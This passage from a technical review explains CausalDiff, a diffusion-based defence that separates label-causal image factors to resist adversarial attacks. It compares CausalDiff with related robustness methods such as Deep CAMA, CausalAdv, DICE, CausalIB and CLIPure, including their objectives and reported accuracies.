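A perfect reconstruction would require s and z to record every detail of the image, including details that do not matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on how much the factors may hold: maximise I(X,Y;S,Z) subject to I(X;S,Z) ≤ I_c, for some constant I_c. The standard way to handle such a limit is to subtract the limited quantity from the objective with a weight λ. With the constants removed, this gives what they call the causal information bottleneck:

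I(X;S,Z) + I(Y;S) − I(S;Z) − λ · I(X;S,Z)

The first and last terms contain the same quantity with opposite signs. Merging them would give (1 − λ) · I(X;S,Z), but the sign of 1 − λ is not known in advance, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the two terms separately. The first becomes a measure of how well the network rebuilds images, and the last becomes a limit on how far the factors for one image may differ from a fixed reference distribution.

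### From the objective to a loss

None of these quantities can be computed exactly for photographs, so training uses a substitute for each.

| Term | Substitute in the loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;S,Z), to be raised | Denoising error when the network receives s and z | 1 |
| I(Y;S), to be raised | Cross-entropy of the classifier that reads s | 0.01 |
| I(S;Z), to be lowered | CLUB estimate of the shared information | 0.00001 |
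| λ · I(X;S,Z), to be lowered | KL divergence between the encoder's output and a fixed distribution | 0.01 |

The loss is the weighted sum of the four substitutes. The weights don't reflect how important each term is, because the terms are on different scales.

Two inequalities let the denoising error stand in for I(X;S,Z). First, I(X;S,Z) is at least the average of the model's estimate of log p(x|s,z), plus a constant. Second, that estimate is at least the negative denoising error plus another constant, which is the inequality behind likelihood maximisation with s and z as extra inputs. Reducing the error therefore raises a lower bound on I(X;S,Z). Strictly, the bound needs a particular weight for each noise level, but Zhang and colleagues set every weight to 1, a common simplification that Chen and colleagues describe as a way to improve image quality.

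The cross-entropy works the same way for the label. If the classifier can predict the label from s, s must contain information about the label.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the encoder's distribution over s and z for a given image with a fixed one, such as a standard normal distribution. If the two matched for every image, s and z would carry no information about the image. Recording details of the image increases the penalty, so the network should keep only details that reduce the other loss terms by more than that increase.

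### Estimating how much s and z share

The remaining substitute comes from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*. Most earlier estimators gave a lower bound on mutual information. A lower bound is the wrong tool for reducing mutual information, because training can lower the bound while the true value stays high. CLUB is an upper bound:

I_CLUB(S;Z) = average of log p(s|z) over matched pairs − average of log p(s|z) over all pairings

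A matched pair is an s and a z from the same image, and a mismatched pair is an s and a z from different images. Take an image of a horse and one of a ship. If the horse's z makes the horse's s look likely and the ship's s look unlikely, then z contains information about s, and the matched score minus the mismatched score is positive. If z contains no information about s, both kinds of pair get the same score and the difference is zero.

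The proof is short. The gap between I_CLUB and I(S;Z) is the average over s of

log p(s) − [average over z of log p(s|z)]

Since p(s) is the average of p(s|z) over z, this compares the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms. The first is never smaller, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero only when S and Z are independent. When they are dependent, the gap can be large. For two fair coins that agree 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits and CLUB gives about 1.27 bits.

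In practice p(s|z) is unknown, so a small network learns to predict s from z. Cheng and colleagues note that the resulting estimate may no longer be an upper bound, although it either remains one or comes close to the true value if the predictor is accurate. A poor predictor can miss a dependence. One that ignored z completely would give matched and mismatched pairs the same score, and the estimate would be zero however much information s and z shared. A low estimate in training is therefore good evidence of separation only if the predictor is accurate.

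The predictor also has to be updated as the encoder changes, since every change to the encoder alters the relationship between s and z. Cheng and colleagues alternate between fitting the predictor to the current factors and changing the encoder to lower the estimate. Zhang and colleagues adopt this procedure and update the predictor after every batch of images.

Cheng and colleagues had already used the estimate in a system similar to CausalDiff. It split each image into a content vector and a domain vector, where the domain is the dataset the image comes from. A classifier read only the content vector, and training reduced the information the two vectors shared. They tested the system without an attacker, by moving from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 59.9% for a classifier trained on the plain digits alone. With a lower bound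 in place of CLUB, the same system still reached 83.3% to 88.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on having an upper bound.

### Comparison with the causal ELBO

Earlier work on similar graphs trained its models with an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed data. Zhang and colleagues write out a causal ELBO for CausalDiff's graph, with one term for rebuilding the image, one for predicting the label from s, and one that keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution. This ELBO bounds the probability of (X,Y) and has no separate −I(S;Z) term. Zhang and colleagues consider that term crucial and say their objective reduces to the causal ELBO when the term's weight is zero.

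The difference is smaller than this suggests. If the fixed distribution treats s and z as independent, as a standard normal distribution does, then the average KL divergence is exactly

I(X;S,Z) + I(S;Z) + KL(p(s) ‖ q(s)) + KL(p(z) ‖ q(z))

where q is the fixed distribution. The ELBO therefore already penalises dependence between the factors, as one part of a larger penalty. In CausalDiff that larger penalty has a weight of 0.01, which is a thousand times the weight of the separate CLUB term, although CLUB can overstate the dependence and so count for more than its weight implies. The separate term adds pressure on I(S;Z) without also restricting how much the factors may record about the image. It did make a measurable difference, since robust accuracy was about four percentage points lower without it.

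### Training in two phases

Training takes 2,000 passes through the data for both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. In the first 1,440, the encoder and the denoising network learn only to rebuild images. Zhang and colleagues split the training because generating images and classifying them differ in difficulty, and so that the second phase starts from a model that can already generate images.

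The first phase uses no labels, and its loss does not distinguish ears from coat colour, so s and z are then just two codes that enter the network in different ways. Training begins to push label information into s in the remaining 560 passes, when the full loss applies and the classifier and the CLUB predictor start from random weights. For CIFAR-100, which has more classes than CIFAR-10 but no more training images, Zhang and colleagues shortened the first phase to 500 passes and added 10,000 generated images to it.

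In both phases, training withholds s and z from the denoising network 10% of the time, so the network has to predict the noise from the noised image alone, as an ordinary diffusion model would. The idea comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which randomly replaced the class label with an empty marker during training. This trained one network to predict the noise both with and without the label. Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions then produced images that fit the label more strongly. Two separate networks would also have worked, but one was simpler and needed no extra parameters. The technique is still in use, for instance in *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026).

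CausalDiff also needs both predictions because it cleans the image with the ordinary diffusion model and infers s and z with the version that receives them. Both models can share one set of weights because s and z are randomly withheld during training.

### Stage one: cleaning the image

An attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph that shows only the head of a brown horse, so that an ordinary classifier labels it, say, "deer". Zhang and colleagues use a similar photograph as an illustration.

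CausalDiff first applies five steps of likelihood maximisation to the pixels, without using s or z. It follows the procedure of Chen and colleagues, except that it draws the noise level from only the 50 lowest levels instead of the whole range. Zhang and colleagues compared denoising errors on 512 clean and attacked images and found that low noise levels separated the two groups better. They attribute this to heavy noise hiding the attacker's pattern. DiffPure adds noise for that purpose, but likelihood maximisation uses noise only to measure how probable the image is, and this measurement cannot guide the removal of a pattern that the noise has hidden.

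After five steps, the horse's head looks much the same to a person. Some of the attacker's pattern has gone and some may remain.

### Stage two: finding factors that explain the image

The encoder now reads the cleaned image and makes a first guess at s and z. This guess would be enough without an attack. A classifier that used the encoder's s without cleaning the image first had 91.99% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Attackers can mislead the encoder as they can any other neural network.

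CausalDiff therefore treats the guess as a starting point and adjusts it:

1. Take several noise levels, evenly spaced over the whole range, and noise the cleaned picture to each level. (The main text of the paper gives five levels and its appendix ten.)
2. Have the denoising network predict the noise each time, using the current s and z, and average the errors.
3. Compute how the average error responds to each number in s and z, and move both vectors a small step in the direction that reduces it.
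4. Repeat from step 1, ten times in all.

The picture does not change during this stage. If s describes a deer and the picture shows a horse, the mismatch should make the noise harder to predict, and the adjustment should move s towards a better description.

A two-pixel example shows why this can undo an attack. Suppose the first pixel always equals s, the second always equals z, and the label is "horse" when s is positive and "deer" when s is negative. An attacker changes the picture from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5), and this small change causes the encoder to return s = −0.4, so the label becomes "deer". But a picture made from s = −0.4 would have a first pixel of −0.4, so its squared error against the attacked picture is 1.3², or 1.69. Reducing the error moves s up towards 0.9, only 0.1 below its original value, and the label is "horse" again.

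This works because only values of s near 0.9 fit the picture in the example. That isn't guaranteed with a real denoising network. If very different values of s produced almost the same error, a small change to the picture could still change the best-fitting s a lot.

It also works only if the adjustment goes far enough. Zhang and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.00001 with momentum. Ignoring momentum, ten steps with a constant gradient move a number in s by 0.0001 times that gradient, so moving it by 0.1 would take a gradient of 1,000. The final factors may therefore stay close to the encoder's guess. That would help the classifier, which was trained only on the encoder's output, but it would make it harder to explain why adding this stage to the bare encoder raised robust accuracy against l∞ attacks from zero to 69.14%. The gradients may be large, or a small correction may be enough for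 most images. The ten steps may also make the attacker's gradients less useful, in which case the score would partly reflect gradient masking.

### Stage three: classifying from s

The classifier uses the adjusted s to select the most probable label, which for this photograph should be "horse". The system discards z, which was needed only to help explain the picture. Without z, s would have had to change to account for the brown coat and the background.

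To see what each factor captured, Zhang and colleagues generated images from s and z separately. For the picture of the horse's head, the image from s showed a generic horse, while the image from z kept the colour of its coat. For attacked pictures, the images generated from s still matched those from the clean originals. In some cases, the images from s seemed to exaggerate features that identify the class, such as a dog's face or the body of a ship.

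These pictures fit the intended division, but they are a few selected examples, and they may also depend on how the network handles missing inputs. In training, s and z are either both present or both absent, so the network was never trained to generate a picture from only one of them. A diffusion model also fills in whatever the factor leaves unspecified to produce a plausible picture. A complete horse generated from a photograph of a head shows that s indicates a horse, but the legs come from what the model learned from other horses.

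### What it means to clean the meaning

Zhang and colleagues describe CausalDiff as semantic-level purification. The second stage does not change the picture, so any of the attacker's pattern that survived the first stage is still in the pixels. The system instead tries to keep that pattern out of s, the only part of the description that affects the label.

Some of the pattern may be too fine or too unusual for any combination of s and z to reproduce. This part affects neither factor and remains as an error that the adjustment cannot remove. The bottleneck makes this more likely because it tends to keep small details out of the factors. Some of the pattern may go into z, as Zhang and colleagues intend. For example, if an attack makes the horse's coat slightly redder and z records coat colour, z can absorb the change without affecting the label. The rest goes into s. A slight bend in the outline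 of the ears would probably go there, because s should record ear shape.

However, the second stage does not specifically direct the pattern towards z. It adjusts s and z together to reduce a single error, and it would change s more if that reduced the error further. Where the pattern goes depends on what s and z came to represent during training. The classifier must still classify correctly despite whatever reaches s, as it does despite the ordinary variation among horses.

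The word "semantic" describes the kind of variable the system adjusts. The system makes the same adjustment for clean and attacked images, without recognising an attack or identifying which parts of the picture are false.

### Why the pixel stage remains

Separating the factors is not sufficient, so CausalDiff first cleans the pixels. Zhang and colleagues justify this stage by the order in which an attacked image is made. S and Z produce a natural image, and the attacker then changes it. Their inference reverses that order, first removing as much of the attacker's change as possible and then inferring the factors from the result.

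The encoder and the denoising network learned only from unaltered images, so both are least reliable on images unlike those. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the encoder fails under attack, since it poorly models images very close to each training image. Moving the picture back towards natural images therefore also gives the encoder an easier input and the adjustment a better starting point.

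The two stages use the same weights but can run separately, and they worked better together. Under l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the full system scored 83.01%, compared with 69.14% without the pixel stage and 74.61% with pixel cleaning followed by a standard classifier. Pixel cleaning takes little time, as the search for s and z takes most of the nearly five seconds the system needs per image.

Keeping the pixel stage brings back part of the problem that latent cleaning was meant to avoid. The defender does not have to choose how much of the picture to replace with noise, but still has to choose the number of cleaning steps, their size and the noise levels to use. Zhang and colleagues used five steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and the 50 lowest noise levels. Their algorithm does not include Chen and colleagues' cap on the change to each pixel, so these settings alone determine how far the picture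 can move. The second stage has comparable settings, which control how far s and z can move from the encoder's guess.

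## Other defences that separate or clean latent features

CausalDiff learns from unattacked images to separate features, and it defends mainly at test time. A defence can use label-causal factors without doing either. Some other defences train on attacked images and then classify in the ordinary way, though they differ in which features they separate. One defence cleans latent features without separating them.

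### Deep CAMA: the attack as a cause of the image

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the manipulation itself into the causal graph. Their deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA, gives an image X three causes. Y is the label. M is whatever someone could change artificially, such as the position of a handwritten digit. Z covers the remaining causes, such as the writer's style. All three arrows point into X, so the category produces the picture, the reverse of CausalDiff's arrow between S and Y. Nothing corresponds to S, because the label itself takes that place, and M and Z together cover what CausalDiff puts into Z alone. The probability of any combination of values is

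p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x | y, z, m)

A manipulation changes M but not how the three causes produce an image. A model that has learned this process could represent a shifted 7 as an ordinary 7 plus a shift.

When all the training images are clean, training fixes m at 0, meaning "no manipulation", and maximises a lower bound on log p(x, y):

average over z of log [ p(x | y, z, m = 0) · p(y) · p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ]

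Here q is an encoder's estimate of z. If manipulated images are available, the user can add them and only has to say which images are clean. The model infers m for the manipulated ones.

Deep CAMA is a generative classifier, like the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues. It infers m and z to score each label. It is built on a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of model that encodes an image into a few latent variables and reconstructs the image from them.

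After training on clean images alone, the model has no experience of any m other than 0. Zhang, Zhang and Li therefore let it keep learning from the test images, without their labels:

1. For each test image, compute the lower bound for every possible label and combine the results into a lower bound on log p(x).
2. Adjust the network to raise this bound, but only the parts that infer m from an image or turn m into features.
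3. Mix in training images with their labels, and leave the parts that process the label and Z fixed.

They first tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network trained with vertically shifted digits became worse at recognising horizontally shifted ones, but deep CAMA did not. Fine-tuning deep CAMA on just 1% of the shifted test digits was enough to make it much better at that kind of shift. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts neither improved nor reduced its accuracy on horizontal shifts. Without fine-tuning, it was only slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted digits, and Zhang, Zhang and Li say they claim no more than that.

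Deep CAMA was much more robust than an ordinary network on MNIST against PGD and its single-step predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. Classifiers of this kind label fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the test on that dataset used only aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA scored 88.85% on clean images, and an ordinary network scored 95.60%. Fine-tuning mostly added 5 to 8 points under attack, but failed against PGD at the largest limit, 0.2.

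The fine-tuning gains are weak evidence of robustness. In the attack experiments, the model adapted to the entire attacked test set. In the aeroplane and frog test, Zhang, Zhang and Li measured accuracy on the attacked images before and after fine-tuning, so the attack did not account for fine-tuning. The graph also does not match the threat, because it makes M independent of Y, whereas a gradient attack depends on both the true label and the victim's weights. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks and leave them to future work.

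One of the deep CAMA experiments also bears on CausalDiff's assumed graph. The researchers generated artificial data from a known graph, then built deep CAMA on a wrong version that swapped some effects of the label with other causes of those effects. The model did about as well with one pair swapped as with the correct graph, but became significantly less robust when more pairs were swapped. A slightly wrong graph may therefore be good enough, though nobody can run the same check on photographs because their true graph is unknown.

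*Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (2021) also separates the adversarial perturbation from the latent vector of the natural image, then rebuilds a clean image for an ordinary classifier. It does not separate label-causal from label-non-causal features, so the rebuilt image keeps non-causal ones such as background and coat colour.

### Training on attacked images

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) avoids deep CAMA's mismatch because the perturbation in its graph depends on the image, the label and the network's weights, as it does in a real white-box attack. The rest of the graph is much the same as CausalDiff's, with content in place of S and style in place of Z.

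They argue that small perturbations barely change the style. What changes is the relationship between style and label. As in the earlier coin-flip example, style and label are correlated once the image is known, so a network can learn to predict the label partly from style. An attacker can then choose perturbations for which that prediction fails. CausalAdv trains the network so that the relationship is the same with and without an attack. Writing X̃ for the attacked image and z for a style, the objective is to minimise

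distance[ p(Y | X), p(Y | X̃) ] + λ · average over z of distance[ p(Y | X, z), p(Y | X̃, z) ]

In practice, the network turns an image into a vector, and two linear maps extract a content part and a style part from it. The maps are orthogonal, which makes the two parts independent if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume. Random noise added to the style part simulates the many styles that the formula averages over. One classifier takes the content part as input and another takes the style part, and both are trained on attacked images.

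CausalAdv and CausalDiff share a graph, but CausalAdv trains its style part to predict the label, whereas CausalDiff tries to remove label information from Z. CausalAdv assumes that style and label are linked and tries to stop the attacker from changing that link.

Without its style term, CausalAdv-M is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, so comparing the two isolates the causal part's contribution. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, adding the term raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.58% to 51.56%. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy from 52.46% to 54.09%. A smaller network was almost as accurate under an attack that also targeted the style term (51.68%) as under ordinary PGD (51.82%). The gain looks real, but it is about two points on top of robustness that comes mainly from training on attacks. The style term also lowered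 the smaller network's clean accuracy from 83.56% to 80.42% when each method was stopped at its best point.

DICE, short for domain-attack invariant causal learning, divides the image before the network reads it. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, describe the method as follows:

1. Compute how strongly the loss of a reference classifier responds to each pixel.
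2. Set the pixels with the strongest response to zero. What remains is a sample of the "confounder", meaning background and other features that merely accompany the label.
3. Store such samples from many images.
4. Classify each image in combination with the stored samples, and train on attacked images as well.

The last step approximates a formula from causal inference called the back-door adjustment:

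p(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of p(Y | X, z) · p(z)

The notation do(X) means setting the image by intervention instead of observing it. If a horse is combined with many backgrounds in proportion to how common they are, no single background can determine the label. DICE's weak point is how it divides pixels into causal and non-causal ones. A classifier's loss may respond strongly to a pixel because the pixel is part of a horse's ear, or because the classifier relies on a fragile pattern there. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns predict labels well, so DICE may treat them as causal.

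Ness and colleagues rebuilt DICE and CausalAdv on the same network and tested them alongside deep CAMA and CaaM. CaaM was designed to recognise objects in unusual surroundings. It uses an attention mask to pick out causal features, treats the remaining features as the confounder, and groups training images with similar confounders. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over seven gradient attacks with perturbation limits of 8/255 for l∞ and 1 for l2.

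| Method | Trained on attacks | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Yes | 99.3 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| DICE | Yes | 99.1 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| Deep CAMA | No | 95.6 | 81.8 | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| CaaM | No | 99.6 | 18.3 | 83.6 | 4.5 |

CaaM had the highest clean accuracy but almost no robustness on CIFAR-10, so a mechanism for separating causal features does not by itself protect a classifier. CausalAdv and DICE did best, but both trained on PGD and several of the seven attacks were versions of PGD, so the comparison cannot show how they would handle a different type of attack. Deep CAMA trained on slightly shifted images instead of attacked ones and kept about two thirds of its low CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, which fits the view that modelling how a class produces an image helps even when the model is poor.

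In *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) separate class-specific features from class-irrelevant ones. Their premise is that an attack changes the class-irrelevant features and ideally leaves the class-specific ones alone. They train their network, DRRDN, to extract the class-specific features from both natural and attacked images and to make the two versions match. Their main theoretical result is that good separation and matching reduce the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

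Another paper from the same year, *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (Yang et al., 2021), found nearly the opposite. Yang et al. trained a network G to rebuild an image x without the information that identifies its class. The difference x − G(x) is the class-dependent part, and it contained most of the attacker's perturbation. They therefore looked for signs of an attack in x − G(x) and classified from G(x), even though training was meant to remove class information from G(x). Classifying from G(x) worked better than classifying x itself.

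The classifier does better on the remainder, x − G(x), possibly because the remainder contains whatever predicts the class most efficiently, including fragile patterns, even though a network trained on G(x) can still recognise a horse in it. If so, the disagreement is partly about definitions, because labels alone teach a network which features predict the class, and those need not be the features that determine it. CausalDiff also learns S by predicting labels, so it could have the same problem, but it guards against this by also requiring S and Z to rebuild the image.

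### Noise in place of attacks

Causal information bottleneck training, or CausalIB, needs no attacked images. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, start from the ordinary information bottleneck. With H for the network's internal features, it minimises

−I(H;Y) + α · I(H;X)

so that the features keep information about the label and discard other information about the image. This compresses content and style alike. To distinguish them, Hua and colleagues borrow the instrumental variable from statistics. This is a quantity that affects the outcome only through the variable of interest and has nothing to do with the confounder. Their instrument is random noise, which they add to the features.

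Suppose the output is 2x + 5, where x is a content feature and the 5 comes from style. At x = 1 the output is 7. If noise raises x by 0.5, the output becomes 8. Dividing the change in output (1) by the noise (0.5) gives 2, the content weight, because the style term cancels out. CausalIB computes this ratio for several draws of noise and adds a penalty, with weight β, when the ratios differ.

The cancellation is exact only in a linear model, which Hua and colleagues list as one of the method's shortcomings. The method also adds noise to a whole layer, which may encode style as well as content. If it does, the penalty mainly makes the output respond evenly to small changes in any feature, which should improve robustness whether or not the method separates style from content.

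On MNIST with an l∞ limit of 50/255, adding the penalty to the bottleneck raised accuracy under PGD from 38.98% to 53.71%, although a much larger β reduced it to 20.49%. On CIFAR-10, CausalIB had 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 18.60% for the ordinary bottleneck. Adversarial training was much more accurate under PGD, at 61.20% compared with CausalIB's 35.89%, but was about six points less accurate on clean images.

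Hua and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, since earlier work had suspected it in bottleneck methods. One sign of masking is that black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones. The check was inconclusive because the PGD scores on CIFAR-10, 36.02% for black-box and 35.89% for white-box, differed by much less than the variation between runs. The AutoAttack score is better evidence because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

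A later version, *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025), works with either ordinary or adversarial training. It can also be added to vision transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones in the original tests. This makes it more of an add-on to other defences than an alternative.

### Later generative approaches

Deep CAMA's main practical problem was its low accuracy on photographs. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by giving a similar model both the image and features from VGG16, an ordinary pre-trained network. The model explains both in terms of the label, the manipulation and the remaining causes. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from under 50% with deep CAMA to 92.48%.

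Training uses only clean images and fixes m at 0, but at test time the model draws m from an encoder. The training objective, as written, does not include that encoder, so it does not train the encoder to recognise manipulations. Deep CAMA filled this gap by fine-tuning at test time, which the hybrid does not do. Any robustness the hybrid has therefore probably comes from classifying generatively rather than from identifying the attack.

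Zhao and colleagues report more than 80% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.05 and 50% at 0.1. They state that PGD used the l2 distance. If their pixel scale is the usual one, even their largest limit, 0.2, is well below the standard 0.5. They tested with FGSM and PGD but not AutoAttack. The model also draws latent variables at random, and a gradient attack that does not average over those draws may be weaker than it appears. VGG16 supplies the accuracy the generative model lacked, but apparently also brings some of its own weaknesses. Taking features from deeper in VGG16 slightly raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, and this comparison depends less on the strength of the attack than the accuracy figures do.

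*An Effective Adversarial Defense Framework* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that evaluates its output. The generator is a VAE with an extra module that makes its latent variables form distinct clusters. The second network has the same architecture as the protected classifier. It scores features on how well they classify and how well they withstand perturbation, and this score is part of the training loss. The method aims to separate robust features from the rest, whereas CausalDiff selects features by their place in a causal graph, with robustness as an expected result.

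Li, Hu and colleagues report adversarial accuracies of 93.69% on MNIST, 77.21% on CIFAR-10 and 58.91% on CIFAR-100, with little loss of clean accuracy. These figures are comparable with AutoAttack scores only if the attacks used were as strong as AutoAttack.

The main separating methods compare with CausalDiff as follows.

| Method | What it separates | Attacked images in training | Work at test time |
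|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | Label-causal factors from all others | No | Cleans pixels, then searches for s and z |
| Deep CAMA | Label, manipulation and remaining causes | Optional | Scores every label, and can fine-tune on test images |
| CausalAdv | Content from style | Yes | Ordinary classification |
| DICE | Sensitive pixels from the rest | Yes | Combines the image with stored samples |
| DRRDN | Class-specific from class-irrelevant features | Yes | Classifies from the class-specific part |
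| CausalIB | Content from style, by means of noise | Optional | Ordinary classification |
| Hybrid of Zhao and colleagues | Label, manipulation and remaining causes | No | Scores every label |

The methods that train on attacks need little computation at test time, but like adversarial training, they depend on the attacks chosen. Test-time methods can adapt to each image, but they need more computation to run and are harder to evaluate because the attacker has to compute gradients through the whole procedure.

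### CLIPure: cleaning without separating

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) works entirely at test time and does not separate features. It builds on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training gives matching images and captions a high cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

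CLIP can classify images without training on the specific classes. The user writes a text such as "a photo of a horse" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. Zhang, Bi and colleagues average 80 such phrasings per class. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of undefended CLIP on CIFAR-10 to zero.

CLIPure leaves the pixels alone and edits the image's embedding:

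1. Encode the image and split its embedding into a length and a direction.
2. Estimate how likely the embedding is to come from a natural image.
3. Move the direction a small step towards higher likelihood, then restore the length.
4. Repeat from the split in step 1 a fixed number of times.
5. Compare the result with the class texts and choose the most similar.

Separating a vector's length from its direction matters because CLIP compares vectors only by direction. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues adjusted whole vectors instead, they struggled to get above 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet, whatever settings they tried. They chose to work on embeddings partly because a bound on "purification risk" suggests that cleaning is easier where natural and attacked inputs are further apart.

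The two versions of CLIPure estimate likelihood differently. CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion prior from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The prior is a diffusion model that generates CLIP image embeddings instead of pictures. CLIPure-Diff applies Chen and colleagues' likelihood maximisation to the embedding, and the prior predicts the noise given the incomplete text "a photo of a".

CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It uses the cosine similarity between the image and the text "a photo of a" as the likelihood, on the idea that a natural image should resemble a photograph of something. This makes it fast, taking only 1.14 times as long per image as plain CLIP. CLIPure-Diff took about 28 times as long as plain CLIP, likelihood maximisation on pixels about 694 times, and DiffPure more than 6,000 times.

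CLIPure-Cos is simple enough to work out what its cleaning can do. Let u be the direction of the image, b the direction of the incomplete text, k their cosine similarity and η the step size. The similarity rises fastest in the direction b − k·u, so one step gives

new u = (1 − ηk) · u + η · b

Further steps only change the proportions of u and b in the mixture. If tc is the direction of the text for class c, the score of that class after one step is, up to a common scale,

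(1 − ηk) · (u · tc) + η · (b · tc)

As long as ηk is below 1, cleaning therefore amounts to adding a bonus to each class's original score. The bonus is larger for classes whose texts more closely resemble "a photo of a", and the order of the classes by bonus is the same for every image.

For example, suppose an attack on a horse photograph leaves scores of 0.24 for "horse" and 0.26 for "deer", and the similarities of these class texts to the incomplete text are 0.80 and 0.75. Adding a bonus of half the similarity gives totals of 0.64 for "horse" and 0.635 for "deer", so the cleaning undoes the attack. But an unattacked deer photograph with the same scores and similarities would also be classified as "horse". The cleaning would also make it easier for an attack to turn a deer into a horse.

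Such a correction seems unlikely to protect every class at once. The same algebra does not apply to CLIPure-Diff, because its prior can move different embeddings in different directions. Zhang, Bi and colleagues originally reported very high robustness for both versions, but their paper now carries a notice that the test was not a genuine adaptive attack and led to gradient obfuscation (also called gradient masking).

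### What CLIPure gains and loses by not separating S from Z

CLIPure needs no causal graph, so it avoids questions about which way the arrows run and whether S and Z are independent. It also needs no training for a particular set of labels. CausalDiff would have to relearn its factors if the task changed from naming animals to sorting horses by colour. CLIP's embedding keeps the animal, its colour and its surroundings together, and the user can classify images by any of them by changing the texts.

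The texts do provide a kind of separation. With ten classes, the predicted label depends only on the differences between ten text vectors, which span at most nine directions in an embedding with several hundred dimensions. Changes in any other direction don't affect the label. But this offers little protection against an attacker who knows the class texts and can target those nine directions.

Unlike CausalDiff, which can record part of an attack in z and then discard z, CLIPure keeps all features in one vector. A change that the cleaning does not remove can therefore still alter the class scores.

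CLIPure also does not use the image again after encoding it, whereas CausalDiff and deep CAMA both test their latent factors by how well those factors explain the image. If an attack has moved a horse's embedding to a place typical of deer photographs, the embedding is already likely, and raising its likelihood further need not move it back towards "horse". Cleaning pixels carries less of this risk, because a small change to the pixels leaves most of the horse visible but can move the embedding a long way.

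*CausalCLIP* (Liu, Qin and He, 2025), however, does split a CLIP embedding, to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones, with no adversarial attacks involved. The system learns a mask that multiplies each number in the embedding by a value between 0 and 1. One classifier uses the part the mask keeps, and a second is trained to give the same answer from the part it removes. Training adjusts the mask until the second classifier fails, and also penalises statistical dependence between the two parts. After training on images from one diffusion model, the system averaged 90.45% accuracy over 15 test collections, most of them from other generators, compared with 85.83% for the next best method.

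The "causal" features here are traces of how an image was made, which CausalDiff should ignore when classifying an animal. The split therefore requires labelled data and a fixed classification task, which CLIPure does not need. If the split were used as a defence, an attacker who can alter the embedding might also be able to alter which parts of it the classifier reads, because a small network computes the mask from the embedding.

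## The theoretical case that latent cleaning adapts to different attacks

The best cleaning strength for a pixel purifier depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why CausalDiff should not have this problem. It can attribute the attacker's change to Z and leave S intact. It infers s and z anew for each image instead of applying one noise level to all images. It also keeps the evidence for the label in S, whereas denoising the pixels can erase it. In the CLIPure paper, Zhang, Bi and colleagues add that latent spaces are smoother than pixel space and separate attacked inputs from clean ones more clearly.

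### Whether Z can absorb an attack

Liu and colleagues make a similar suggestion in passing, treating adversarial noise as one more factor that varies without determining the label. A linear example shows when this works. Let an image be

x = s·a + z·b

where a and b are fixed patterns of pixel values, and s and z are single numbers. Let s be 1 for a horse and 0 for a deer, so that the classifier answers "horse" when s is above 0.5. The defence receives x + δ, where δ is the attacker's change, and chooses the s and z whose image is closest to it in l2 distance. This is a least-squares fit, and its error in s is at most

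‖δ‖ / (‖a‖ · sin θ)

where θ is the angle between a and b. The table gives this maximum for a change of length 0.5, the usual l2 limit.

| Length of a | Angle between a and b | Largest error in s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90° | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10° | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 90° | 1 |

The attacker can easily turn the horse into a deer when a has length 0.5, but no attack within the limit can do so when a has length 10, even if the two patterns are only 10 degrees apart.

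If δ points along b, only z changes, as Zhang and colleagues intend. But an attacker who knows the model will choose the most damaging direction, which is the part of a that is perpendicular to b, and z cannot account for any change in that direction.

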